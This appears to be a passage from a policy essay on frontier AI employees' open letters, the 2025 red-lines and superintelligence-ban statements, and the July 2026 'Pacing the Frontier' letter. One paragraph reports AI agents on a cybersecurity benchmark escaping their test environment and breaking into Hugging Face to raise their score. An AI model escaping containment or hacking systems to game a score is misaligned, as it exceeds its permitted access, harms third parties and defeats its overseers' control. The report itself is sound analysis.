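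The list of recipients does not include journalists, independent experts or the public. SB 53 therefore gives much stronger protection to an employee who files a confidential report than to one who signs an open letter. *A Right to Warn* had called for protection for both. The law also protects only people who meet its definition of a covered employee, which excludes some people at AI companies.

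Employees who speak publicly still depend heavily on what their companies choose to tolerate. OpenAI's 2024 promises removed the most obvious financial threat to people who leave, but they were one company's promises about its own contracts. They also do little for current staff who worry about their next promotion.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI safety laws. Senator Scott Wiener's office ranks these and California's as the three strongest state laws. But an American state can do little to protect a researcher at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London or at Z.ai in China. This would be a practical problem for any binding international limit, because employees would often be the first to notice a violation, and those in some countries might have no safe way to report it.

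## The red lines call and the superintelligence prohibition of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, campaigners published two statements that came closer to calling for binding international limits on AI than any earlier open letter that AI company staff had signed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September, asked governments to agree on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. A few senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence. A month later, nobody in the leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had signed it.

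### What the red lines call would forbid

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that people will find it increasingly difficult to control. It calls for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The agreement would build on promises companies have already made, so that "all advanced AI providers are accountable to shared thresholds".

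That last request probably made the call easier for insiders to sign. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and several have written rules that do so. Under its rules, for example, OpenAI must halt development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified good enough safeguards. An employee who trusts her company to keep that promise can expect a treaty to add little to its obligations and to hold its competitors to the same standard. If she doesn't trust it, she has even more reason to want a treaty. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) cites research that companies keep such promises only about 52 per cent of the time.

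The organisers give ten examples of possible red lines. Six are about how people use AI. Besides the ban on handing over nuclear launch authority, they would forbid:

- weapons that kill people without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that pose as human without disclosing what they are
- generating child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with children
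- using AI that is more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations

A frontier AI company could accept all six and keep its research plans, though it might lose some government contracts and have to change some products.

The four examples about the behaviour of AI systems come closer to limiting what a company builds. One would forbid deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Another would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and a third would forbid systems that people could not switch off after losing control of them.

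The remaining example would forbid developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". This is the closest the campaign comes to restricting recursive self-improvement, and its effect would depend on what counts as authorization. If a manager could authorize a year of automated research with one signature, a company could hand nearly all of its research to AI and still comply. If humans had to approve each improvement, the rule would greatly slow automated research. Because the campaign leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, could sign without saying what kind of authorization he wanted.

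### Who signed it from inside the companies

Pachocki, Wojciech Zaremba, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind are the best-known insiders on the list. The list also includes Peter Norvig, a director of engineering at Google, and Kate Crawford, a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research. Some of these people may have signed after the launch, because the number of prominent signers has grown from just over 200 to more than 300.

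Jackson noted at the launch that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had not joined, although each had signed one of the 2023 statements. She pointed to the demand for binding rules as the crucial difference, and wrote that AI companies do not usually support outside oversight because they think their growth depends on freedom to innovate. This is probably part of the explanation, but Pachocki and Zaremba signed even though they also had a lot to gain from OpenAI's growth. Chief executives also have another reason to hesitate, because governments and investors would treat their signatures as company policy.

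Z.ai is the only frontier AI company on the campaign's list of organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let senior staff sign but did not endorse the call. Pachocki, who signed the call, was still OpenAI's chief scientist when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

### The end-2026 deadline

The signers gave governments about fifteen months to reach an agreement and put it into operation. The organisers' own plan was more modest. By the end of 2026 they hoped for one of two things:

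- a resolution of the UN General Assembly that would welcome the red lines and invite negotiations
- a joint statement by ministers from willing states that would launch negotiations for a binding treaty

Even if the plan had worked perfectly, governments would have started negotiating a treaty around the time the signers wanted the agreement in operation.

The organisers had also suggested that states endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. In their account of the campaign's progress, they mention a meeting they held in Delhi during the summit, but no endorsement by the states there. They also list six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, including loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation of the public. The organisers see this as a sign that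 agreement is possible, but it's weak evidence because people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them already.

By July 2026 the campaign had not secured a resolution, ministerial statement or agreement. The organisers were looking ahead to a UN dialogue in Geneva that month, the General Assembly in September and France's presidency of the G7, which runs until 31 December.

An enforceable agreement by the deadline is very unlikely. The US government has rejected global governance of AI, and treaties are slow even when the major powers want them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the campaign cites as a precedent, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect four years later. States could still announce negotiations before the year ends. That would fulfil the organisers' plan, but it would be much less than the agreement Zaremba and the others asked for.

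### Who signed the call for a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* drew far more signers than the red lines call but fewer well-placed insiders. It had more than 120,000 signers by December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. In its November tally, the institute counted only fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without naming them.

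Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had personally invited the head of every US frontier AI company to sign and that none had accepted. Harrison Dupré noted in *Steves Unite* that Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had not signed. Peng Zhang of Z.ai was the only chief executive of a frontier AI company who did, which makes Z.ai the only such company whose top leadership is linked to both texts.

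Tegmark also reported that someone at one of the top companies would have signed if he had not feared the effect on his career. This is a single anonymous case, reported by the person collecting the signatures. To address such fears, Tegmark let employees email him to say they would sign if a number of colleagues of their choosing also did. Someone afraid of being the only signer at her company could, for example, pledge to sign if ten colleagues did.

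By November no company had more than six signers, so anyone who would sign only with ten colleagues was still waiting. The published count may therefore leave out some people who were willing to sign in a group, but there is no way to tell how many.

### What the ban would mean in practice

Supporters of the ban disagreed about how much it would forbid. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (The Decoder, *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*). The text uses the word "prohibition", but Russell's reading is defensible because the ban would end once its two conditions were met. Until then, the distinction would matter little to a company that had to stop its main project.

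Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed the statement because he thought it covered only projects that might plausibly produce superintelligence, not ordinary AI. He added that people who expect superintelligence to be many years away should expect a reasonable version of the proposed ban to have almost no effect until then.

Dean Ball, who later signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an OpenAI employee, thought the call for a ban was counterproductive. In Mowshowitz's account, Ball argued that if one country stopped and others didn't, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. A ban would therefore need a global organisation strong enough to stop everyone, and Ball feared it would have almost unchecked power. He also objected to the condition that developers first show superintelligence to be safe, because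 he did not see how the necessary research would continue under the ban.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ball that a vague statement of values can show that many people care about a problem, and that detailed plans can come later. Tegmark compared the call for a ban to early campaigns against child labour, whose supporters did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Another critic pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without setting up an all-powerful authority.

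These are good answers to the complaint that the text is vague, but they do less to answer Ball's point about enforcement. Unlike a ban on factory work for children, which protects a country's own children whatever its neighbours do, a ban on superintelligence protects a country only if other countries also comply. It would need some form of international inspection, and the signers had not said what kind they would accept.

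Ball's two decisions are consistent. In 2025 he rejected a ban because he thought nobody knew how to enforce it safely, and in 2026 he supported a letter asking the US government to help develop the means of slowing AI. Other insiders may have reasoned the same way, so their absence from the 2025 list may not reflect indifference to the risk.

### The argument over speaking out

That same autumn, safety researchers argued about whether their colleagues inside AI companies had a duty to speak publicly. They argued on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write, under Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau's post *Safety researchers should take public stance* (2025).

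Bagiński and Buteau wrote their post for people who think the race to build advanced AI may well cause human extinction, who would prefer a ban, and who work at an AI company because they hope to make it a little safer. They asked these people to state their preference for a ban publicly. Such employees could keep their jobs and even try to help their company win the race, as long as they made clear that they would rather see everyone stop.

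The argument rests on a coordination problem. Suppose most researchers at every company would support a halt if the others did too. As long as they keep quiet, each will assume the rest want to continue, and so will politicians. Bagiński and Buteau compare this to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts the others goes after the rabbit.

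They also argue that silence makes good intentions impossible to check. Outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher who says she joined a company to make it safer did so for that reason or because she wanted an interesting job with a high salary. A public statement that might annoy her employer would be evidence of her sincerity, because someone who did not believe it would be less likely to make it. They therefore ask other people who worry about AI to admire employees who speak out and to be deeply sceptical of those who don't.

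Leo Gao of OpenAI was among the insiders who replied. He said that "racing to build superintelligence before we know how to make it not kill everyone" seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to do it. He added that he had said so loudly and repeatedly before. When he signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, he compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

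Another commenter, probably the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, disagreed with much of the post and opposed any ban or pause on AI development, but supported Gao's right to speak his mind and thought OpenAI and its competitors should have cultures in which employees feel free to do so. The commenter hoped to review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Barak published a "non-review" of it on 28 September 2025. If Barak wrote the comment, he probably did so several weeks before the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out, so he was opposing bans in general rather than the statement itself.

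A third view came from someone who worked on making OpenAI's models more capable and felt good about it. This person opposed a ban on AI because it would deprive people of benefits, and because developers would keep accumulating computing power during the ban, which could make progress very sudden once it ended. But the same person would "happily support" a ban on dangerous superintelligence, and thought the chance of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. For someone with these beliefs, a ban on superintelligence alone is easy to support, because it would not forbid anything the company is about to do.

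An Anthropic employee who also worked on capabilities went much further than Gao. The employee was about 70 per cent confident that a decades-long worldwide moratorium would be substantially better than the current path, but would probably prefer to slow progress by a factor of five to ten and keep the option of a pause. The employee regularly said such things inside Anthropic without much social penalty, and did not expect the same at other companies.

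### The case for staying quiet

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 under his own name, gave the most detailed reply to Bagiński and Buteau. He did not think a ban was politically achievable or that governments would implement it well. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one with a better chance. He also thought publicly calling for a ban would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company.

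Nanda worried that senior managers at Google DeepMind would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He did not expect the company to fire anyone for a single statement, but he said large companies control what researchers tell the public in milder ways. They decide who may speak to journalists or appear on podcasts, and their press offices often insist on the right to edit recordings. He thought an employee who repeatedly caused trouble would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might risk dismissal only by continuing to give them against instructions.

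Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought it was a serious drawback that listeners hear a company's safety researchers discuss promising technical work and conclude that the experts have things under control. He said several elected officials had told him they noticed when people at AI companies warned of great danger without asking anyone to stop them. He considered saying "there's lots of risk" very different from asking for every AI company to be shut down, including the speaker's own.

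Nanda agreed that the messages differed but doubted that enough people would send the stronger one. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the AI companies' thousands of employees did so. Soares replied that even twelve respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to discuss.

The fifteen signatures on the *Statement on Superintelligence* were consistent with Nanda's guess. The 1,171 signatures on the July 2026 letter do not contradict it, because that letter did not ask governments to stop anyone. Soares's claim about the effect of a small group is harder to test. Many more insiders spoke publicly in 2026, but AI had changed so much by then that the fifteen signers may have had little influence on their decision to speak.

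One commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, especially at OpenAI. In hindsight there was often nothing specific to fear. The commenter felt this even when leaving OpenAI would hardly have mattered. So fear of retaliation can keep people silent even if no manager threatens them, and an employer's truthful statement that it has punished nobody does not show that its staff feel free to speak.

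Nanda's position seems stronger as an explanation of his own choice than as advice to everyone. A researcher who opposes a ban should not pretend to support one, and Nanda asked readers to remember that people can stay silent because they disagree. But a researcher with little influence over management has less to lose by speaking. Nanda also accepted that public silence could mislead people, though he thought that risk was worth taking.

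### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Some of the groups behind the two texts also became involved in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized the company, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Encode and The Midas Project both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

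Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had campaigned for California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed less than two weeks earlier.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding the group. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. Kwon gave a reasonable justification for asking about funding, but he didn't explain well why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill in a dispute over its corporate structure.

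At least one senior employee objected. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the company's conduct did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

These subpoenas may have discouraged people from signing the *Statement on Superintelligence*, although OpenAI did not send them to punish signatories, since the statement had not yet come out when Calvin wrote his post. An OpenAI employee deciding in late October whether to sign would have just seen a senior colleague suggest that mild criticism could end his career. Her employer's lawyers were also pursuing the organisation asking for her signature.

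### Why a cofounder might sign one and not the other

Zaremba signed the 2023 extinction statement, the red lines call and the July 2026 letter. According to the institute's tally, he had not signed the call for a ban on superintelligence as of November 2025. The four questions may help explain why a cofounder would make these choices.

The two texts differ most in what they would limit. Nolan notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are all trying to build superintelligence. A cofounder who signed the call for a ban would be asking governments to outlaw his company's main goal, which would probably reduce the value of his shares. He could support most of the example red lines without giving up that goal or reducing the value of his shares.

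The red lines call is more explicit about law and enforcement than the call for a ban on superintelligence, and in one way this makes it easier for an insider to sign. An international agreement would also bind competitors in China and elsewhere. The call for a ban does not specify whether one country should go first, so an American executive could reasonably fear that only American companies would stop.

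The timing of the red lines call is also easier for companies to accept. Its signers set a deadline for diplomats, and no company would have to change anything until governments had chosen the limits. The ban would apply immediately and end only when there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support, even if OpenAI believed that its own tests proved a system safe. In the institute's poll, 64 per cent of American adults said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable.

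A commenter in the LessWrong debate who had signed both the 2023 pause letter and an open letter on red lines gave another reason to avoid a ban in 2025. The commenter thought the pause letter had been a little premature, because calling for a halt too early could use up political support that would be more valuable later, when there was better evidence of danger and AI systems could help with safety research during the pause. Someone with this view could want a binding limit but decline to sign a call for one that starts immediately.

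The organisers may also have mattered. The Future of Life Institute had written the pause letter, which attacked the AI companies directly, and Musk had signed it. The red lines campaign had no such history with OpenAI, and Zaremba's name appeared on a selective list beside former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

None of this shows that Zaremba or Pachocki acted out of self-interest. Someone who believes that superintelligence will do enormous good, and that careful developers can make it safe, would make the same choices as someone protecting the value of his shares. The motives of the fifteen employees who signed the call for a ban are easier to infer, because they asked governments to stop work that their employers were funding.

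## The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI down. *Pacing the Frontier*, their letter, did not call for an immediate slowdown or a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter.

### What the signers asked for

The statement is seven sentences long. The signers begin by writing that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this "is not guaranteed". They then write that the leading AI companies believe "they could be close to automating AI research". They add that there is a real risk of AI improving too fast for people to understand or control it. They do not mention extinction, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all mentioned in 2023.

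In the fourth sentence, the signers say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. The words "may" and "option" soften the claim.

According to the letter's fifth and sixth sentences, the companies can't solve the problem themselves because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools for slowing down together. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had partly answered him by asking for an international effort, but they did not mention China or suggest what might persuade its government to take part.

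The request comes last, and it leaves a lot open:

- The US government would "support an international effort", which could mean leading it, paying for it or merely approving of it.
- The effort could be a treaty negotiation, but a research project shared by a few friendly governments would also qualify.
- The effort would produce "technical and governance tools" for pacing. It would not set a pace.
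- The tools would apply to "automated AI development", which the signers do not define. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, according to Axios. The phrase could therefore cover nearly everything Anthropic does, or only research that AI systems carry out without people.

Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, signed but commented that people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing meant.

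The signers present their request as building on existing work to monitor frontier model releases. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had started to restrict some of these releases. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the reference to existing work as a pitch to the White House. That seems right, since the administration had argued that international governance of AI would hold the United States back against China.

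### What the tools might be

The signers do not list any tools, but Mowshowitz's post and the signers' own comments suggest what they could be. One possible technical tool comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. They found that the numbers a model computes as it runs can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough about how it ran the model. In principle, an inspector could rerun a sample of a company's declared work and check that the numbers matched. If they didn't, the company might be using its chips for something else, such as training a model it had promised not to train.

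Governance tools would include rules about who may order a slowdown, on what evidence and for how long. Tim Fist, whose suggestions Mowshowitz discusses, would start with more expertise inside government, more transparency from companies and better enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks diplomacy must start as well, because it takes time.

Several signers also warned against designing the pacing badly. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote in the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* that poorly designed pacing could do more harm than good, and that any thresholds should reflect measured risk. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders couldn't examine. This matters especially for automated AI research, because a company can use a model to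 build its successor without releasing either. The existing work the signers mention monitors releases, so it would not detect this. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted companies to disclose how they train frontier models and use them internally.

The US government could grant the letter's whole request without restricting what any company trains. A few signers said they wanted more. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for "binding regulatory oversight" now. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that any serious attempt to buy time would have to be enforceable and internationally coordinated, and that the United States should keep its lead. Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, suggested the treaty that protects the ozone layer as a model. Other signers had much milder views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools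 would not be "expansive or excessive". The total number of signers therefore does not measure support for a binding international limit.

### How the letter came about

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, a week before the letter came out.

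The breach probably helped the organisers collect names, and Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign" in his comment. But it probably didn't prompt the letter. The statement doesn't mention it, and a week is a short time for people at several rival companies to agree on wording. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI.

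Two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the previous autumn.

According to Axios, Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Axios does not report which words OpenAI influenced. His remark means that *Pacing the Frontier* was not purely a staff initiative, unlike the 2024 letter in which OpenAI employees backed a California bill that their company opposed.

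### The precedent of the military AI letter

Employees of rival companies had organised together earlier that year over military uses of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms that Anthropic had rejected. Employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse those terms.

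More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

The signers argued that the government was making each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If Google's staff knew that OpenAI's staff also objected, they could press their managers to refuse without assuming that OpenAI would take the contract. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

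In April, about 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to block classified Pentagon deals, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026). Google nevertheless agreed to let the Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, according to the post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who tried to prevent this, later resigned. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he asked many senior people to act and nearly all declined.

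Google's employees had more success in 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out some military uses of AI. It dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

The February letter showed that employees of competing companies could gather hundreds of verified signatures quickly, but it asked their employers to turn down government contracts. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something employers could support without giving up much, which probably helped it attract executives.

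### Who signed

The launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,134 signers, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. A few of the named signers are hard to identify because they are listed only by a first name or a pseudonym. One of them, an OpenAI employee known online as Roon, said he had signed with his real name but the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

The letter had 1,224 signers when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) summarised that summer's letters in *Open letters about AI development*. More than five-sixths of those 1,324 were already on the launch-day list, so the organisers must have collected most of the names in private. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Bloomberg had reported on the petition while employees were still circulating it.

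Nearly all of Anthropic's leadership signed, including Amodei, his cofounders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining. OpenAI's leading signers include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, but not Altman. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed along with Dawn Song. The most senior signers from Google are Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on safety and alignment. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI for a company called Safe Superintelligence, had signed by 2 August.

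Some signers had previously signed much stronger texts. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 pause letter, and William Saunders, by then at Anthropic, had signed both 2024 letters after leaving OpenAI. Others had been more cautious. Neel Nanda had argued in 2025 against calling publicly for a ban, but he signed this letter and wrote that having the option of a coordinated change of pace was "obviously good".

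All but 18 of the launch-day signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, including 62 at Meta. Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had one signer each. Nobody from xAI had signed, which Mowshowitz called the only conspicuous absence.

### What share of staff signed

Andrew Trask based his percentages on these numbers from the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
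|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The signature counts are fairly reliable. Trask got them by searching the website for each company's name, which could count someone twice if the name also appears in their job title. But all three figures are within 20 of the counts in the launch-day copy, and more people were signing that evening.

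The staff figures are less reliable because LinkedIn bases its count on people's own profiles, so it can include people who have left and miss people who don't use the site. The error for OpenAI is probably modest, because Axios reported in February that estimates put its workforce below 10,000 and the company was growing.

The figure for Google is the least useful because Trask compared signers from all of Google with a staff count that seems to cover only DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people in 2025, so 199 signers would be about 0.1 per cent of its staff. The true share for DeepMind is probably between 0.1 per cent and Trask's figure.

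The overall percentage, even if accurate, probably understates support among leading researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on the most senior people, and notes that "a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed".

### How the companies responded

Anthropic gave the clearest endorsement and pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before. In a comment to CNN, it said the tools included the ability to slow AI development, which is more explicit than the letter's request. Gold quotes this comment in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, but wrongly reports that the signers urged the government to slow AI development.

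OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company had also used the words "at some point" before the 2023 pause letter, and more than three years later it still gave no date or test for when that point would arrive. Altman said on a podcast that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

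Google gave Bloomberg a vaguer statement, quoted by Metz and Ghaffary: "We are committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society." This neither supports nor opposes the letter. Google may have been reluctant to commit to a position that some of its own leaders accepted. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had recently proposed a standards body for frontier AI within the US government. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the letter, said he supported having the ability to slow down.

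Meta declined to comment, but on the day the letter came out, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reports. He told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Zuckerberg wanted to make what he called "personal superintelligence" widely available so that a few companies and governments would not control the future. That same week, Meta and other companies also defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

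Zhao and the other 61 signers at Meta warned about a danger that Zuckerberg, their chief executive, thought his rivals exaggerated. His view and the letter are still logically compatible, since governments could build tools for pacing and never use them.

### The argument over the wording

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was progress but still a "far cry from real candor". He criticised it clause by clause, and Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, replied to him:

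| Words in the letter | Soares's criticism | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future "is not guaranteed" | Far too mild, when experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20 per cent or over 90 | Agrees that this is the weakest sentence |
| "To realize AI's potential" | Presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care | Too harsh a reading, though the phrase could have been better |
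| "Address emerging risks" | Readers will think of hacking, while signers may mean AI replacing humanity | Deliberately ambiguous, and rightly so |
| "Develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" | Almost useless once AI is rapidly improving itself | Necessary, though not enough |
| "Pace" | A weasel word | A very strong choice |

Soares compared the signers to engineers who knew their bridge might collapse but began a joint statement by saying it could greatly improve people's commutes. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. He thought the signers could be blunt about what they might need, since the sentence already contained "may need".

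Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but thought far fewer people would have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. He believed the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing the support of important people.

The comments support Mowshowitz on this. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who was "not in favor of stopping", called the letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". Achiam and Hadfield would probably have refused to sign a stronger letter too. Nobody can say how many signatures a blunter letter would have received, but OpenAI seems very unlikely to have helped write one.

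Soares is right about the drawback. An official could take "emerging risks" to mean hacking without misreading the phrase, respond with better cybersecurity standards, and believe they had met the request. The signers who feared human extinction would have gained very little.

The organisers reduced this problem by letting signers publish comments beside their names. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". But only 70 of the 1,134 launch-day signers left a comment, and few were as blunt.

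Fist also complained that the letter contained no evidence about the risks that would convince a lawmaker. Mowshowitz thought that including such evidence, or a list of measures, would have been a serious mistake. By his reasoning about signatures, every extra claim would have given someone a reason not to sign. The word "pacing" spread quickly, and by September the legislators whose letter the New York State Assembly published were using it to demand coordination between companies.

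### What staff signatures show when the employer agrees

Employees take little risk by signing a petition that their chief executive has also signed, and they may even hope that their manager will notice. The 533 signatures from Anthropic are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the 15 from OpenAI staff who supported California's bill in 2024 against their company's wishes.

The signatures still have some value as evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI made their public statements only after the letter came out. Most people on the launch-day list had therefore signed without knowing that their employer would endorse it. This argument is weaker for Anthropic, where employees may have known that Amodei and his cofounders were signing.

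If Anthropic had put strong pressure on its staff, many more of them would probably have signed. Trask estimated that about nine in ten had not signed as of the first evening. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring Altman back. They had much more at stake, including their jobs and the value of their shares, and the letter reached nearly everyone. The lower share in 2026 suggests that signing was a choice, though it doesn't mean that the rest of the staff disagreed with *Pacing the Frontier*.

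Meta's 62 signers are better evidence of independent opinion, because their company did not endorse the letter and their chief executive was publicly arguing for a different approach. Google did not endorse the letter either. One Google signer, Swante Scholz, wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

The anonymous signatures are poor evidence that signers feared their own employers. Dozens of the 267 came from Anthropic, where staff had little reason to fear punishment for agreeing with their chief executive. They may instead have wanted to avoid online abuse or trouble with a future employer.

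The letter gives little indication of what staff would support next. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause". But David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an "indefinite ban on AI development". Wildeford may be right about most of the signers, but the signatures alone cannot confirm it, because someone who wants a ban and someone who hopes never to slow down could both sign the same request for tools.

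## The chief executives' proposals of September to November 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI down, but did not say how much to slow it or who should decide. That autumn, two chief executives published their own proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted Congress to give regulators the power to block dangerous models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Neither proposed a binding international limit, though Amodei also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China.

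### Amodei's three steps

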